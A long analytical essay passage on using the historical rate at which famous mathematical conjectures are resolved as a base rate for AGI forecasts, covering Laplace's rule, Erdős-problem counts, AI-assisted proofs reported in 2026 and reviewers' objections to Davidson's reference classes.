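Comparing Wikipedia's list from 2022 with a later one would not be a reliable substitute, because the removal of a conjecture proved long ago could look like a new resolution. In July 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Talk:Unsolved problems in mathematics*, a reader pointed out that the unsolved section still included the Erdős–Heilbronn conjecture, which J. A. Dias da Silva and Yahya ould Hamidoune had proved in 1994, and an editor removed it.

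Partial results are harder to count. In 2025 Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. The conjecture remains open in higher dimensions, so whether their proof counts depends on how the dataset states the problem. The disproof of Ravenel's telescope conjecture in 2023 is a clearer case, but a few well-known examples give only a minimum for the number of conjectures resolved. A proper count requires checking all 206 entries and applying one rule to the partial results.

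The same difficulty will arise in the five-year window. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge used an AI model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one can reverse a map built from polynomials. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* explains that the counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, though it could still be true in fewer. Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the conjecture in 1939, according to the blog post *the tool is not the author*, so it was 87 years old. This is Lipton and Regan's crossing age, where the two rules give nearly the same chance for the next year, so the case hardly favours either rule.

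The missing three-year count is more valuable because its window ended before the AI results of 2026. The count in 2027 will mix any effect of age with the effect of new AI tools.

### Years as trials, and conjectures that fall together

In the comments on Sempere's post, one reader asked how a rule about trials could produce an answer in years. Using days or months instead would have given a different distribution.

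The objection is correct in principle. Sevilla and Erdil illustrate it with a hypothetical region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. If each trial lasts a decade, Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also have none. If each trial lasts a year, the chance is 11/21, or about 52 per cent, and it approaches one half as the trials get shorter.

Sempere replied that the length of a trial hardly matters for conjectures that have been open for a while. If a conjecture has been open for 20 years, yearly trials give a 4.5 per cent chance that it will be resolved in the next year, and by his calculation monthly trials give 4.8 per cent. The critic had offered to bet that switching to months would make all the predicted waits 12 times shorter, but withdrew the offer after realising that the conjectures on the list were not new. The objection would have been decisive for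 new conjectures, just as the length of a trial changed what Laplace's rule implied for AGI in 1956.

The same reader doubted that success with conjectures would show much about Laplace's rule elsewhere, since the rule would clearly fail for human lifespans. An 80-year-old does not have a 50% chance of living another 80 years, because the risk of death rises with age. Sempere had suggested repeating the experiment on other topics. The objection matters for his aim of testing a general forecasting rule, but not for what the experiment could show about conjectures.

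Another reader wondered whether mathematicians had in any sense tried to square the circle in every year between antiquity and 1882, when Ferdinand von Lindemann's work showed it was impossible. If they hadn't, many of those years were not failed trials, and the rule would be too pessimistic about old problems. The honeycomb conjecture raises the same difficulty. Sempere didn't address this point.

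The most damaging objection is that resolutions are correlated. A new technique may settle several conjectures at once, and a proof of a general statement also proves its special cases. The experiment is then closer to a single draw from the possible yearly rates than to 206 separate draws. Sempere removes the most extreme cases by keeping only one version of equivalent problems, but his program still treats the remaining conjectures as independent, so his intervals are too narrow.

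If the overall pace of resolution in a given window could easily be 30 per cent higher or lower than predicted, the 90 per cent interval for Laplace's rule would widen from 6–16 to about 3–18 over three years, and from 23–40 to about 14–49 over ten. The ten-year interval would then include most of the counts expected at a constant 1 in 100. Waiting longer helps much less than the original intervals suggest, because more years reduce the chance error in the count but not the uncertainty about the overall pace.

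Sempere agreed that the experiment was like a single draw but still expected it to be informative. He also said he liked Laplace's rule a little less than before, because it may miss the inner structure of what it predicts.

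## 2024 to 2026: has the rate of resolution changed?

These rates come from years when people proved the conjectures, sometimes with a computer's help. Applying them to the future assumes that they will stay constant, and Sempere's experiment can't test that yet because its results haven't been counted. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) includes a list of proofs, which is the nearest substitute for the decades before AI systems contributed.

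The list is a side check in a paper about how fast knowledge as a whole grows. Kang and colleagues treat each publication as a belief and each citation as one belief building on another. For each year, they map the citations among all publications so far and calculate two kinds of entropy, a measure of uncertainty, one of which takes into account how publications descend from one another. They measure knowledge as the difference between the two, which is the uncertainty that this structure removes. In their data on 213 million publications, the number of publications grew exponentially, while knowledge by this measure grew nearly linearly. They acknowledge that the measure is new and not yet widely accepted.

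An independent check used 61 conjectures proved since 1960, collected with help from a Wikipedia list and experts. Grouping the conjectures by the year they were proved and averaging how long each group had stayed open gave 32 yearly averages. Two rank correlations were weak, and two trend tests found no significant change in these averages.

This is a weak test, partly because the yearly averages vary so much. The only conjecture listed for 1995 had been open for 13 years, while the average for 1998 is 221 years because Thomas Hales proved Kepler's conjecture of 1611. The list also leaves out disproofs and open conjectures.

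A bigger problem is that a change in the annual probability of resolution hardly affects how long solved conjectures had been open. If that probability doubled overnight for every open conjecture, twice as many would be solved the next year, but their average age would be about the same because they would come from the same pool. Detecting a change quickly requires counting resolutions and dividing by the number of open problems.

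The list contains about 10 proofs from each decade from the 1970s to the 1990s, 19 from the 2000s and 9 from the 2010s. If that amounts to steady output, an open conjecture's chance of being proved in a given year must have fallen, because the number of open conjectures grew along with the profession. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of conjectures grew by 2 per cent a year. At that growth rate, steady output halves the chance every 35 years, so a chance of 1 in 100 in 1960 would have dropped to about 1 in 330 by 2020.

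Hisano and Sornette's list suggests the opposite, since the number of resolutions in it grew faster than the number of conjectures. The two lists cover different periods, and both depend on what Wikipedia's editors remembered. The rate at which humans resolve conjectures could have drifted by a factor of two or three in either direction since 1960 without showing up in these data.

### Counting the Erdős problems

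AI systems have settled more of Paul Erdős's problems than problems from any other well-documented collection. Erdős, who died in 1996, posed them in papers and letters throughout his life and offered prizes for some. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* gives several dated counts from the site, and *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) gives a later one. The February total in the table is the number of Erdős conjectures given in Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026), and that number probably comes from the same site.

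| Date | Problems listed | Solved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | nearly 1,000 | – | – |
| January 2026 | – | – | about 700 |
| February 2026 | 1,179 | – | – |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 |

Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, or about 67 a year. The site was growing quickly, so the average number of open problems during that time is a guess. If it was between 300 and 600, the annual rate of resolution was between 11 and 22 per cent.

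The table allows a similar estimate for the period after autumn 2025. The number of open problems fell by 48 between January and August 2026, while the site added about 38 problems. This means that 48 to 86 open problems changed status, depending on how many of the added problems were open when added. Over roughly eight months, that is an annual rate of 11 to 19 per cent.

The two ranges are almost the same, so these counts don't show that the rate of resolution rose. The counts track changes of status, and some of the 111 problems had been solved years before theirs changed, which happened only because someone found or checked the proof. Bloom also wrote on a Lean community chat forum in February 2026 that, for many of the problems, deciding when they count as solved is partly a matter of taste.

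### Old papers and new proofs

AI tools first changed the count of solved Erdős problems in autumn 2025, by finding forgotten papers. The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine of the problems and partial solutions to 11 more. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped mark about 100 problems as solved since October on a tally started by Terence Tao, mostly through literature searches. Semafor reported that by mid-February 2026 an AI tool had produced an original and valid proof in at least two cases.

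If about 100 of roughly 700 open problems were reclassified as solved in four and a half months, the annual rate was nearly 40 per cent. That is well above the earlier range, but it mainly reflects how quickly people found existing solutions. Those problems stopped being open when someone first solved them, so they should never have been counted as censored (still unsolved).

It can be hard to tell whether a solution is new. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a different problem, for which nobody could find an earlier proof.

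In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running the company's Gemini model on 700 problems marked open. The team obtained new solutions to four and existing solutions to nine others, so about 70 per cent of the apparent successes were rediscoveries.

In May another DeepMind team reported that its system had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. The system writes each proof in Lean and uses the error messages to correct itself (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*). *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a later review, found that the nine statements came from seven problems, because some were parts or variants of the same problem. Four of the seven were unambiguously resolved.

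A good deal of the work falls between the old papers and the independent AI proofs, because humans and AI did it together. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they led it to treat the problem as easier than it was. They later resolved another problem with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman and other mathematicians. AI results have also influenced human work. After an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove one version of another famous Erdős conjecture. A strict division into human and AI resolutions would give the AI no credit for the second disproof, though it might not have happened without the first.

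### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

A success rate can't be calculated from announced successes alone, because failed attempts usually go unreported. Adamczewski and Bloom call such successes "a numerator without a denominator". In January 2026 The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database intended to include failures too. In that database, 1 to 2 per cent of AI attempts at Erdős problems succeeded, mostly on the easier ones.

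FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Epoch AI released in September 2026, avoids this by choosing the problems in advance. Bloom selected 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his site in August. He chose those he considered most difficult and interesting, and required that a solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each conjecture is stated in Lean. A model must prove or disprove it in Lean, and an independent checker then tests the proof.

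In the official run, each of five models attempted each conjecture once, with no human guidance and limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The models had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also disproved the oldest conjecture on the list, which Erdős dated to 1931, but that attempt cost $405 and didn't count.

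Epoch also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, Astra resolved five of the conjectures. The score may understate the model's mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and then use up its budget translating it into Lean.

Two out of 68 is a success rate of 3 per cent per attempt, and an attempt lasts at most three days. Repeated attempts are not independent, so this rate cannot be compounded to predict that a year of back-to-back attempts would resolve about 97 per cent of the list. In Epoch's repeated attempts, Astra succeeded 14 times but on only five conjectures, and ten of the successes were on the same two. Running the same model again mostly reproduces results it already has. New resolutions are therefore likely to arrive in bursts, when a laboratory has a better model or spends much more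 on each problem, so an annual rate would describe them poorly.

The list does allow a different measurement, because every problem on it was open on a known date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. If 1 in 170 problems were solved each year, the expected number for the three months between those dates would be 0.1.

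Bloom picked the problems beforehand and had looked into their history, so it is unlikely that the solutions were already in old papers or that the problems only became famous because they were proved. He estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality. However, OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs solved many of the 17 at once, so they are closer to one event than to 17 independent ones.

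Bloom's list also can't be used by itself to compare the rates before and after. Bloom selected problems that were still open, so the list contains no resolutions before August 2026 and can't be used to estimate the earlier rate.

The site's database seems to have lagged behind. It recorded only 11 more solved problems on 17 October than in August, and Willems notes that the dates reflect when the database was updated. Five problems had a Lean solution on file but were still marked unresolved.

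### Why these rates can't sit beside 1 in 170

Even the rate before autumn 2025, at 11 to 22 per cent a year, is between 19 and 37 times the AI Impacts figure. Rediscovered proofs explain part of the difference, and increased attention explains much of the rest. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and forgotten until Bloom's website made them popular. Adamczewski and Bloom write that the solutions often needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. A problem like that may have been open for 50 years without anyone spending a week on it. When people start looking, the easy problems are solved quickly, as in the earlier example of 100 easy and 100 hard conjectures.

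The 68 conjectures in the benchmark are closer to those on Wikipedia's lists, since most have had a lot of attention for decades. But they come mainly from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done best so far, and they must be stated in Lean. Erdős problems are an unusually attractive target for laboratories because they came with a ready-made list and a public scoreboard. A rate measured on these problems may not hold for topology, for example.

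### Navier-Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The 1 in 170 figure should be compared with the famous conjectures, several of which were also resolved in 2026. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the six Millennium Prize Problems still open at the time. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the question had been open for about 90 years.

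OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours on 1 September that others had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems. In an account quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company says it ran its agents on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents reached the Navier-Stokes result after 88 hours, and formalising it in Lean took another 17. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents. OpenAI's researchers put the cost in the millions of dollars.

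The agents found a vortex that becomes thinner and faster until its speed is infinite. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* explains that this settles the "forced" version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force in a proof that flows can break down. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reports OpenAI's claim that its result meets two of the official conditions.

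Lean accepted the formal proof, but on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the argument in the 166-page paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem by a different route, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, the problem is resolved in the sense used here, though mathematicians can't rely on the paper to explain why the result is true.

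Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger Navier-Stokes result on 20 November, the same day as the Riemann proof. Nobody outside their team had checked their result when the Hindustan Times published *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* later that month.

OpenAI's release of 6 October was much larger and is harder to assess. It contained 722 manuscripts by the model behind the Navier-Stokes result, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The release did not resolve 722 conjectures, because some manuscripts give only partial results, such as the two proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Those matching conjectures on Bloom's list are easier to count, because Epoch had finalized the Lean statements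 in advance.

Three more announcements followed on 26 October. The first was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, proposed by Christopher Sogge in 1991, which concerns how strongly waves can concentrate. OpenAI says the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, including those that Wang and Zahl's proof left open. The second was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Both had Lean proofs, but *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи*, a news report from the Bulgarian site Dir.bg, noted that independent review was still to come. The computer scientist Ryan Williams is among those leading the review of the disproof. Even if the disproof is correct, P versus NP stays open, since the puzzles could be easier than the hypothesis implies and still too hard to solve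 quickly.

The third concerned another Millennium problem, on the equations physicists use for the forces inside atoms. OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory is mathematically sound, which is half of what the problem requires. Five outside physicists accepted the claim on 10 November after checking that the Lean code stated the right result. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had published the code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they don't claim to understand fully. The other half of the problem, known as the mass gap, is still open.

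### How many famous conjectures have fallen to AI?

Leaving out partial results like that one, at least six problems of roughly the right fame had an AI resolution by late November 2026.

| Problem | Posed | AI result in 2026 | State of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | Disproof, May | Nine mathematicians examined it and published a simpler version |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | Counterexample in three dimensions, July | Anyone can check the example by calculation |
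| Navier-Stokes problem | about 90 years ago | Breakdown with an outside force, September | Lean proof accepted; the paper gives a different argument |
| Local smoothing and Kakeya conjectures | 1991 (local smoothing) | Proof in all dimensions, October | Lean proof; outside review pending in late October |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 | Disproof, October | Lean proof; outside review pending in late October |
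| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Proof, November | Outside specialists certified the Lean proof |

The Riemann hypothesis, the Jacobian conjecture, the Kakeya conjecture and the Navier-Stokes problem clearly belong on a list of famous conjectures. The other two of the six are well known within their fields, and whether they belong depends on who compiles the list.

A rough comparison can be made with a list of 206 open conjectures, the size of Sempere's. At the historical rate of 1 in 170 a year, about 1.2 of them would be resolved each year. If four of the six resolved in 2026 were on the list, the rate that year was about 1 in 52, and if all six were, it was about 1 in 34, which is three to five times the historical rate. At the historical rate, four or more would be resolved in a year about 3.5 per cent of the time, and six or more about 0.15 per cent of the time. These percentages are too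 low, because they treat the resolutions as independent when two of the six came from the same model in the same month, and because the run of successes prompted the calculation. Including any human proofs from 2026 would raise the observed rate.

Famous conjectures were probably being resolved at a higher rate in 2026 than before. The size of the increase is uncertain, and one year is too short to tell whether it will last.

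A pooled average would barely reflect the change. The earlier data contain 60 resolutions in 10,200 conjecture-years, a rate of 1 in 170 per year. Adding a year with six resolutions among 206 open conjectures raises that only to 1 in 158. Someone who updated the AI Impacts list every year and fitted a single curve to all the data could miss a large change for a decade.

It is also unclear how much of the increase is due to AI. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, people would have resolved the hypothesis at about the same time anyway. The October result in physics builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did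 in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If so, the result took so long because too few people were able and willing to do very complicated work, and AI systems did that work instead.

### A rate that depends on AI progress

If the rate changes over time, the chance that a conjecture stays open for another T years is

exp(−∫₀ᵀ r(u) du),

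where r(u) is the annual rate u years from now. A forecaster then needs the future path of r as well as its past average.

For a conjecture like Goldbach's, the forecast depends much more on how the yearly rate of resolution changes than on whether the past rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in 170. A constant rate of 1 in 170 gives a 6 per cent chance of resolution within ten years. If the 2026 rate of 1 in 34 continued, the chance would be 25 per cent, and if that rate doubled every three years, it would be nearly 70 per cent. The old record can't be used to decide between these forecasts, because the answer depends on how good AI systems become and how much their owners spend on mathematics. The human-only rate would still be a sensible forecast if AI systems had already solved everything within their reach and stopped improving.

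The same dependence is also a problem for AGI forecasts that use the rate. Replacing 1/170 with 1/34 as the first-trial probability in Davidson's formula raises the chance of AGI in 2027–2036 from 4.0 to 8.8 per cent. The whole increase comes from AI systems having proved theorems, which is the kind of evidence Davidson's method leaves out. A forecaster who then raises the result again because AI has become good at mathematics counts the same evidence twice.

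The AI Impacts list avoids this circularity because it was last updated in 2020, before AI systems contributed. Its figure of 1 in 170 can still serve as an estimate of how often people alone resolved famous conjectures, which is what Davidson wanted from it. It is no longer a good estimate of how many will be resolved next year. Forecasting that now requires forecasting AI progress first, so the result can't also be independent evidence about when AGI will arrive.

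## Is a problem that is hard for intellect a fair analogue for building AGI?

A forecaster can learn about AGI from conjectures only if mathematicians working on a famous problem are in roughly the same position as researchers trying to build AGI. Davidson doubted this and ranked conjectures last among his four classes, even though he thought their data were the best. He accepted that no class might have both good data and close relevance, but hoped that several weak arguments together would show which starting values are reasonable.

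The first argument for using conjectures is that forecasters have little discretion over the dates when each was stated and settled. The dates for the 11 technologies in Davidson's preferred class are much less definite. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* dates flight from 1900 to 1969, the year of the moon landing and the jumbo jet. Stopping at the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 would cut the wait from 69 years to 3. Solar power runs from the first panel in 1881 to 2017, when panels supplied 2.6 per cent of the world's electricity, which is not an obvious endpoint. The list of technologies also contains only successes, unlike the lists of conjectures.

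Conjectures also resemble AGI in that someone set the goal before anyone knew how to reach it. The list of technologies includes the standard model of particle physics, dated from 1895 to 1970, but nobody in 1895 was trying to complete the standard model. The supplement acknowledges that goals fixed in advance may succeed less often than open exploration. If so, the technologies make AGI look easier than it is, and conjectures are the fairer comparison. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which Davidson quotes, even describes its starting point as the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence".

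Finally, proving an open conjecture and building AGI both seem to need ideas that nobody has yet. A builder can estimate how long a bridge will take by adding up the steps, but nobody could have done that for Fermat's Last Theorem in 1900 or for AGI in 1956.

Bergal's claim for AI Impacts' data is narrower, because it concerns open theoretical problems in AI. One such problem would be explaining why large neural networks perform so well on data they have never seen, and solving it would not produce AGI. Davidson touches on this gap between solving one problem and building AGI in a hypothetical example that uses "hard computer science problem" as a class. He writes that someone might give that class little weight because AGI is more like a large collection of such problems than any single one.

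### A disproof would not build anything

The rate of 1 in 170 includes disproofs as well as proofs. A proof that no machine could ever match people at every cognitive task would settle whether AGI is possible, but AGI would still not exist. The rate for conjectures is therefore too high to use as the rate for building AGI.

Counting only proofs could lower the forecast substantially. Of the six famous problems that AI had resolved by late November 2026, three ended in a disproof. If a third of the resolutions in the older data were disproofs, the rate of proofs alone would be 1 in 255, and the forecast for AGI by 2036 would fall from 6.4 to 4.8 per cent.

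But AGI is less likely to be impossible than a typical conjecture is to be false. People are generally intelligent, so general intelligence can exist. As *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* notes, AGI could then be impossible only if nothing non-biological can be generally intelligent. Estimating the probability of that directly makes more sense than using the share of mathematical conjectures that are disproved.

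Davidson reserves some probability for AGI being impossible, 10 per cent in his central case. Each year without AGI raises that probability slightly, because failure is certain if AGI is impossible and only likely otherwise. Combining 10 per cent with the conjecture figure gives a 13 per cent chance that AGI is impossible after 64 failed years, and a 5.6 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Starting at 20 per cent lowers the 2036 forecast to 4.8 per cent. The difference between proofs and disproofs also lowers the estimate, but probably by less than a fifth.

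### One advance or many

AGI may require several separate advances. Davidson explores this with a conjunctive model, in which AGI arrives only when researchers have reached every one of a set of independent goals. The goals could be breakthroughs or abilities, such as planning or social skill.

Each goal follows the same formula as AGI did before. If a goal's first-trial probability is 1/M, the chance of reaching it within n years is n/(M + n − 1). With k goals, the chance of having AGI within n years is

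[n/(M + n − 1)]ᵏ.

He then chooses M so that the chance of AGI in the first 100 years is the same as in the single-goal model. The table gives his results for AGI by 2036, plus a row for the conjecture figure, calculated the same way.

| First-trial probability in the single-goal model | One goal | Two goals | 100 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
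| 1/170 (calculated) | 6.4% | 7.8% | 9.8% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 14% | 15% |

More goals raise the forecast because the total probability for the first century is fixed. Reaching every goal in the first few years is very unlikely, so the model moves probability from the early years to the later ones, and by 2021 the early years had passed. Davidson finds this more realistic than the single-goal model, in which AGI was more likely to appear in 1957 than in 1970.

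The result reverses if each goal is as hard as a famous conjecture. Suppose AGI needs two independent advances, each with a first-trial probability of 1/170. The chance of AGI in the first 100 years then drops from 37 to 14 per cent, and the forecast for 2036 from 6.4 to 3.0 per cent, or to 1.3 per cent if AGI needs three such advances.

Whether to hold the century's total fixed depends on how many advances a famous conjecture itself requires. Fermat's Last Theorem needed several. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that a counterexample would produce an impossible kind of curve, Ken Ribet proved the link, and Wiles then proved that such curves couldn't exist. The theorem's 358-year wait includes the time for these steps, so multiplying to account for them would count them twice. Davidson makes a similar point about his historical technologies.

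But he also thinks AGI is unusually conjunctive, which is one reason he sets the starting chance as low as 1/300. That seems right, since his definition covers virtually every cognitive task, while a conjecture is a single statement. Lowering the starting chance from 1/170 to 1/300 and then using two goals gives 5.4 per cent, a modest reduction from 6.4.

Assuming the goals are independent means that quick success with one gives no reason to expect quick success with the next. Davidson concedes that this assumption is fairly unrealistic. If a single method, such as training larger neural networks, advances many abilities together, the single-goal model is closer to the truth.

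Davidson also tried a version in which researchers must complete the steps in order, with no more than one a year. With ten steps, the yearly chance of success takes about 50 years to overtake the single-goal model's. The forecast for 2036 still changes little, because the model doesn't include how many steps researchers have finished and so allows for the possibility that only one remains. Joe Halpern, who reviewed the report, objected to how it handled changes over time. He wrote that if AGI needed three breakthroughs in sequence, the forecaster would have to recalculate the inputs after each one. That would make the forecast more useful, but it would require the judgement about progress that Davidson's method was meant to avoid.

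### More researchers and faster computers

A conjecture may go for years without anyone seriously trying to prove it, while the number of AI researchers and the amount of money spent on AI have grown rapidly. Both facts suggest that 1 in 170 is too low a rate for AGI.

Adjusting the forecast for neglect would be simple if we knew how much of the time mathematicians were seriously working on each conjecture. No one has measured this, but if they worked seriously on the average conjecture in only half the years on record, the rate per year of real effort would be 1 in 85, and the forecast for 2036 would rise to 9.8 per cent.

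A forecast that accounts for growth in research effort needs a model of how effort turns into success. When Davidson defines a trial as a given percentage increase in researcher-years, going from 1,000 to 2,000 counts the same as going from 100,000 to 200,000. This assumes strongly diminishing returns. He also assumes that AI research grows by 11 per cent a year and a typical research field by 4.3 per cent.

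Under these assumptions, one year of AI research is worth ln(1.11)/ln(1.043), or about 2.5, ordinary years. The 64 failed years then count as 159, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. Putting these into his formula with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives

40/(300 + 159 + 39) = 8.0 per cent,

close to the 7.9 per cent he published. With 1/170 it gives 10.9 per cent. The baseline might also be lower, because Hisano and Sornette's data suggest that mathematics grew by only about 2 per cent a year. The forecast is then about 14 per cent. It rises less than the amount of effort does, because the past failures also count for more.

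Computing power grew much faster. Davidson estimates that its price fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020. When trials are defined by computing power, there are so many that the starting chance matters much less. In the calendar-year version, lowering the starting chance from 1/50 to 1/3000 cuts the forecast from 12 to 0.5 per cent. In his most favourable version for computing power, the same change cuts the forecast from 26 to 8.1 per cent. Data on conjectures supply the starting chance, so they are of little use to a forecaster who believes that computing power drives AI progress.

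One reply is that researchers can't buy ideas. If AGI depends on a theory that nobody has thought of, ten times as much computing power may not bring it ten times closer, and AGI would be more like a conjecture. Mathematics has also begun to receive this kind of money, as with OpenAI's attempt on the Navier-Stokes problem, but the data behind the 1 in 170 figure include almost none of that work.

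### Trial and error, or waiting for tools

Some proofs have to wait until someone invents the tools they need. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem as its example of a problem that is simple to state but needed numerous new tools to prove. Without those tools, mathematicians in 1700 would have had almost no chance of proving it, even in a lifetime of work.

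Engineers can often proceed without a theory. They can build a system, see where it fails and change it, and they can sell an imperfect version to pay for the next one. An almost complete proof, by contrast, leaves a conjecture open, although its methods may be valuable. This difference suggests a higher rate of success for AGI than for conjectures. It also makes continued effort more informative about the prospects of success. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* argues that a field with no prospects would eventually lose its researchers, so each further year of serious research is a mildly encouraging sign.

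The contrast is less sharp than it looks, as two readers of Epoch AI's explainer showed when they argued about the light bulb. One said that the earliest attempts at any invention have essentially no chance, and that success becomes nearly inevitable once people understand what it requires. The other replied that Edison found a working filament by testing thousands of plant materials, each about equally likely to work. The first answered that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without making an electric light. Edison ran his tests near the end of a much longer effort, when dozens of working designs already existed.

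Both descriptions can be true of the same invention at different times, as with neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early one in 1958, but they became the leading method in AI only after 2012, when fast processors and large collections of data were available. So AI researchers were also waiting for tools. But the price of computing power had been falling fairly steadily for decades. People could therefore roughly predict when enough of it would be affordable, while nobody could have predicted the ideas that Wiles needed.

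If AGI was almost impossible before the right tools existed, the failures of those years are weak evidence that it is hard. Davidson suggests that forecasters who take this view start counting failures from a later date, though starting in 2000 changes the forecast less than growth in research does. The same argument could apply to conjectures, since the time they stayed open also includes years when nobody had the right tools. Leaving those years out would raise the estimated solution rate for a problem that already has the tools it needs, but a forecaster would first have to know that it has them.

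### What the reviewers said about the classes

Robin Hanson and Halpern each reviewed the full report, and Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser reviewed it together. Halpern saw more value in the conjecture data than Davidson did. He agreed that resolving a conjecture was unlikely to be necessary or sufficient for AGI, but he thought the data were relevant to the chance of a breakthrough, and another kind of breakthrough might matter a great deal for AGI.

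This is probably the best defence of the class. It requires only that intellectual breakthroughs in different fields arrive at broadly similar rates, not that AGI resemble a theorem. Halpern added that the probability depends heavily on what counts as a breakthrough, which was partly why he had little confidence in any of the numbers. Solving a famous conjecture is one possible standard, and a demanding one. If AGI needed only advances of the size that AI researchers make every few years, the rate would be far higher than 1 in 170.

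Davidson credits Hájek and Strasser with connecting reference classes to the number of virtual successes, which should be lower when AGI is only weakly linked to several different classes. Doubt about the analogy with mathematics therefore reduces the weight on 1/170 and makes the estimate fall faster with the years of failure since 1956.

Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by saying that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear in the abstract and introduction, while others scatter them throughout and force readers to dig. Readers of Davidson's report have to dig too, because he explains his thinking about each reference class in a separate supplement, and the classes affect the result more than anything else does.

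The reviewers also proposed other reference classes, including ancient ambitions: immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Only the last has been achieved. If each of the six ambitions is about 2,500 years old, there has been one success in a combined 15,000 years. A first-trial probability of 1/15,000 gives a 0.1 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, one sixtieth of the forecast from conjectures.

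Few people would take that estimate seriously, because for most of those 15,000 years no scientific field was devoted to any of these ambitions. Some of them may also be impossible, whereas Davidson notes that most experts consider AGI feasible. Conjectures fall between the ancient ambitions and the modern technologies in how much research attention they get, since trained people usually work on them, though not always many.

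The reviewers also suggested hard business problems and the time from a technology's inception to its realisation. The time to realisation would describe AGI more directly than conjectures do. But like the 11 technologies, it would leave out inventions that never worked unless someone also recorded those, and they are hard to find. A reader of Davidson's report proposed a useful check on any choice of class. The same starting chance should give sensible forecasts for other technologies in the class, such as mind reading or very accurate ten-year forecasting.

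Halpern also objected to combining everything into a single probability, because this hides how unsure the forecaster is. He would keep several estimates, weight each one, and choose the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest. Regret here is how much worse an action turns out than the best alternative.

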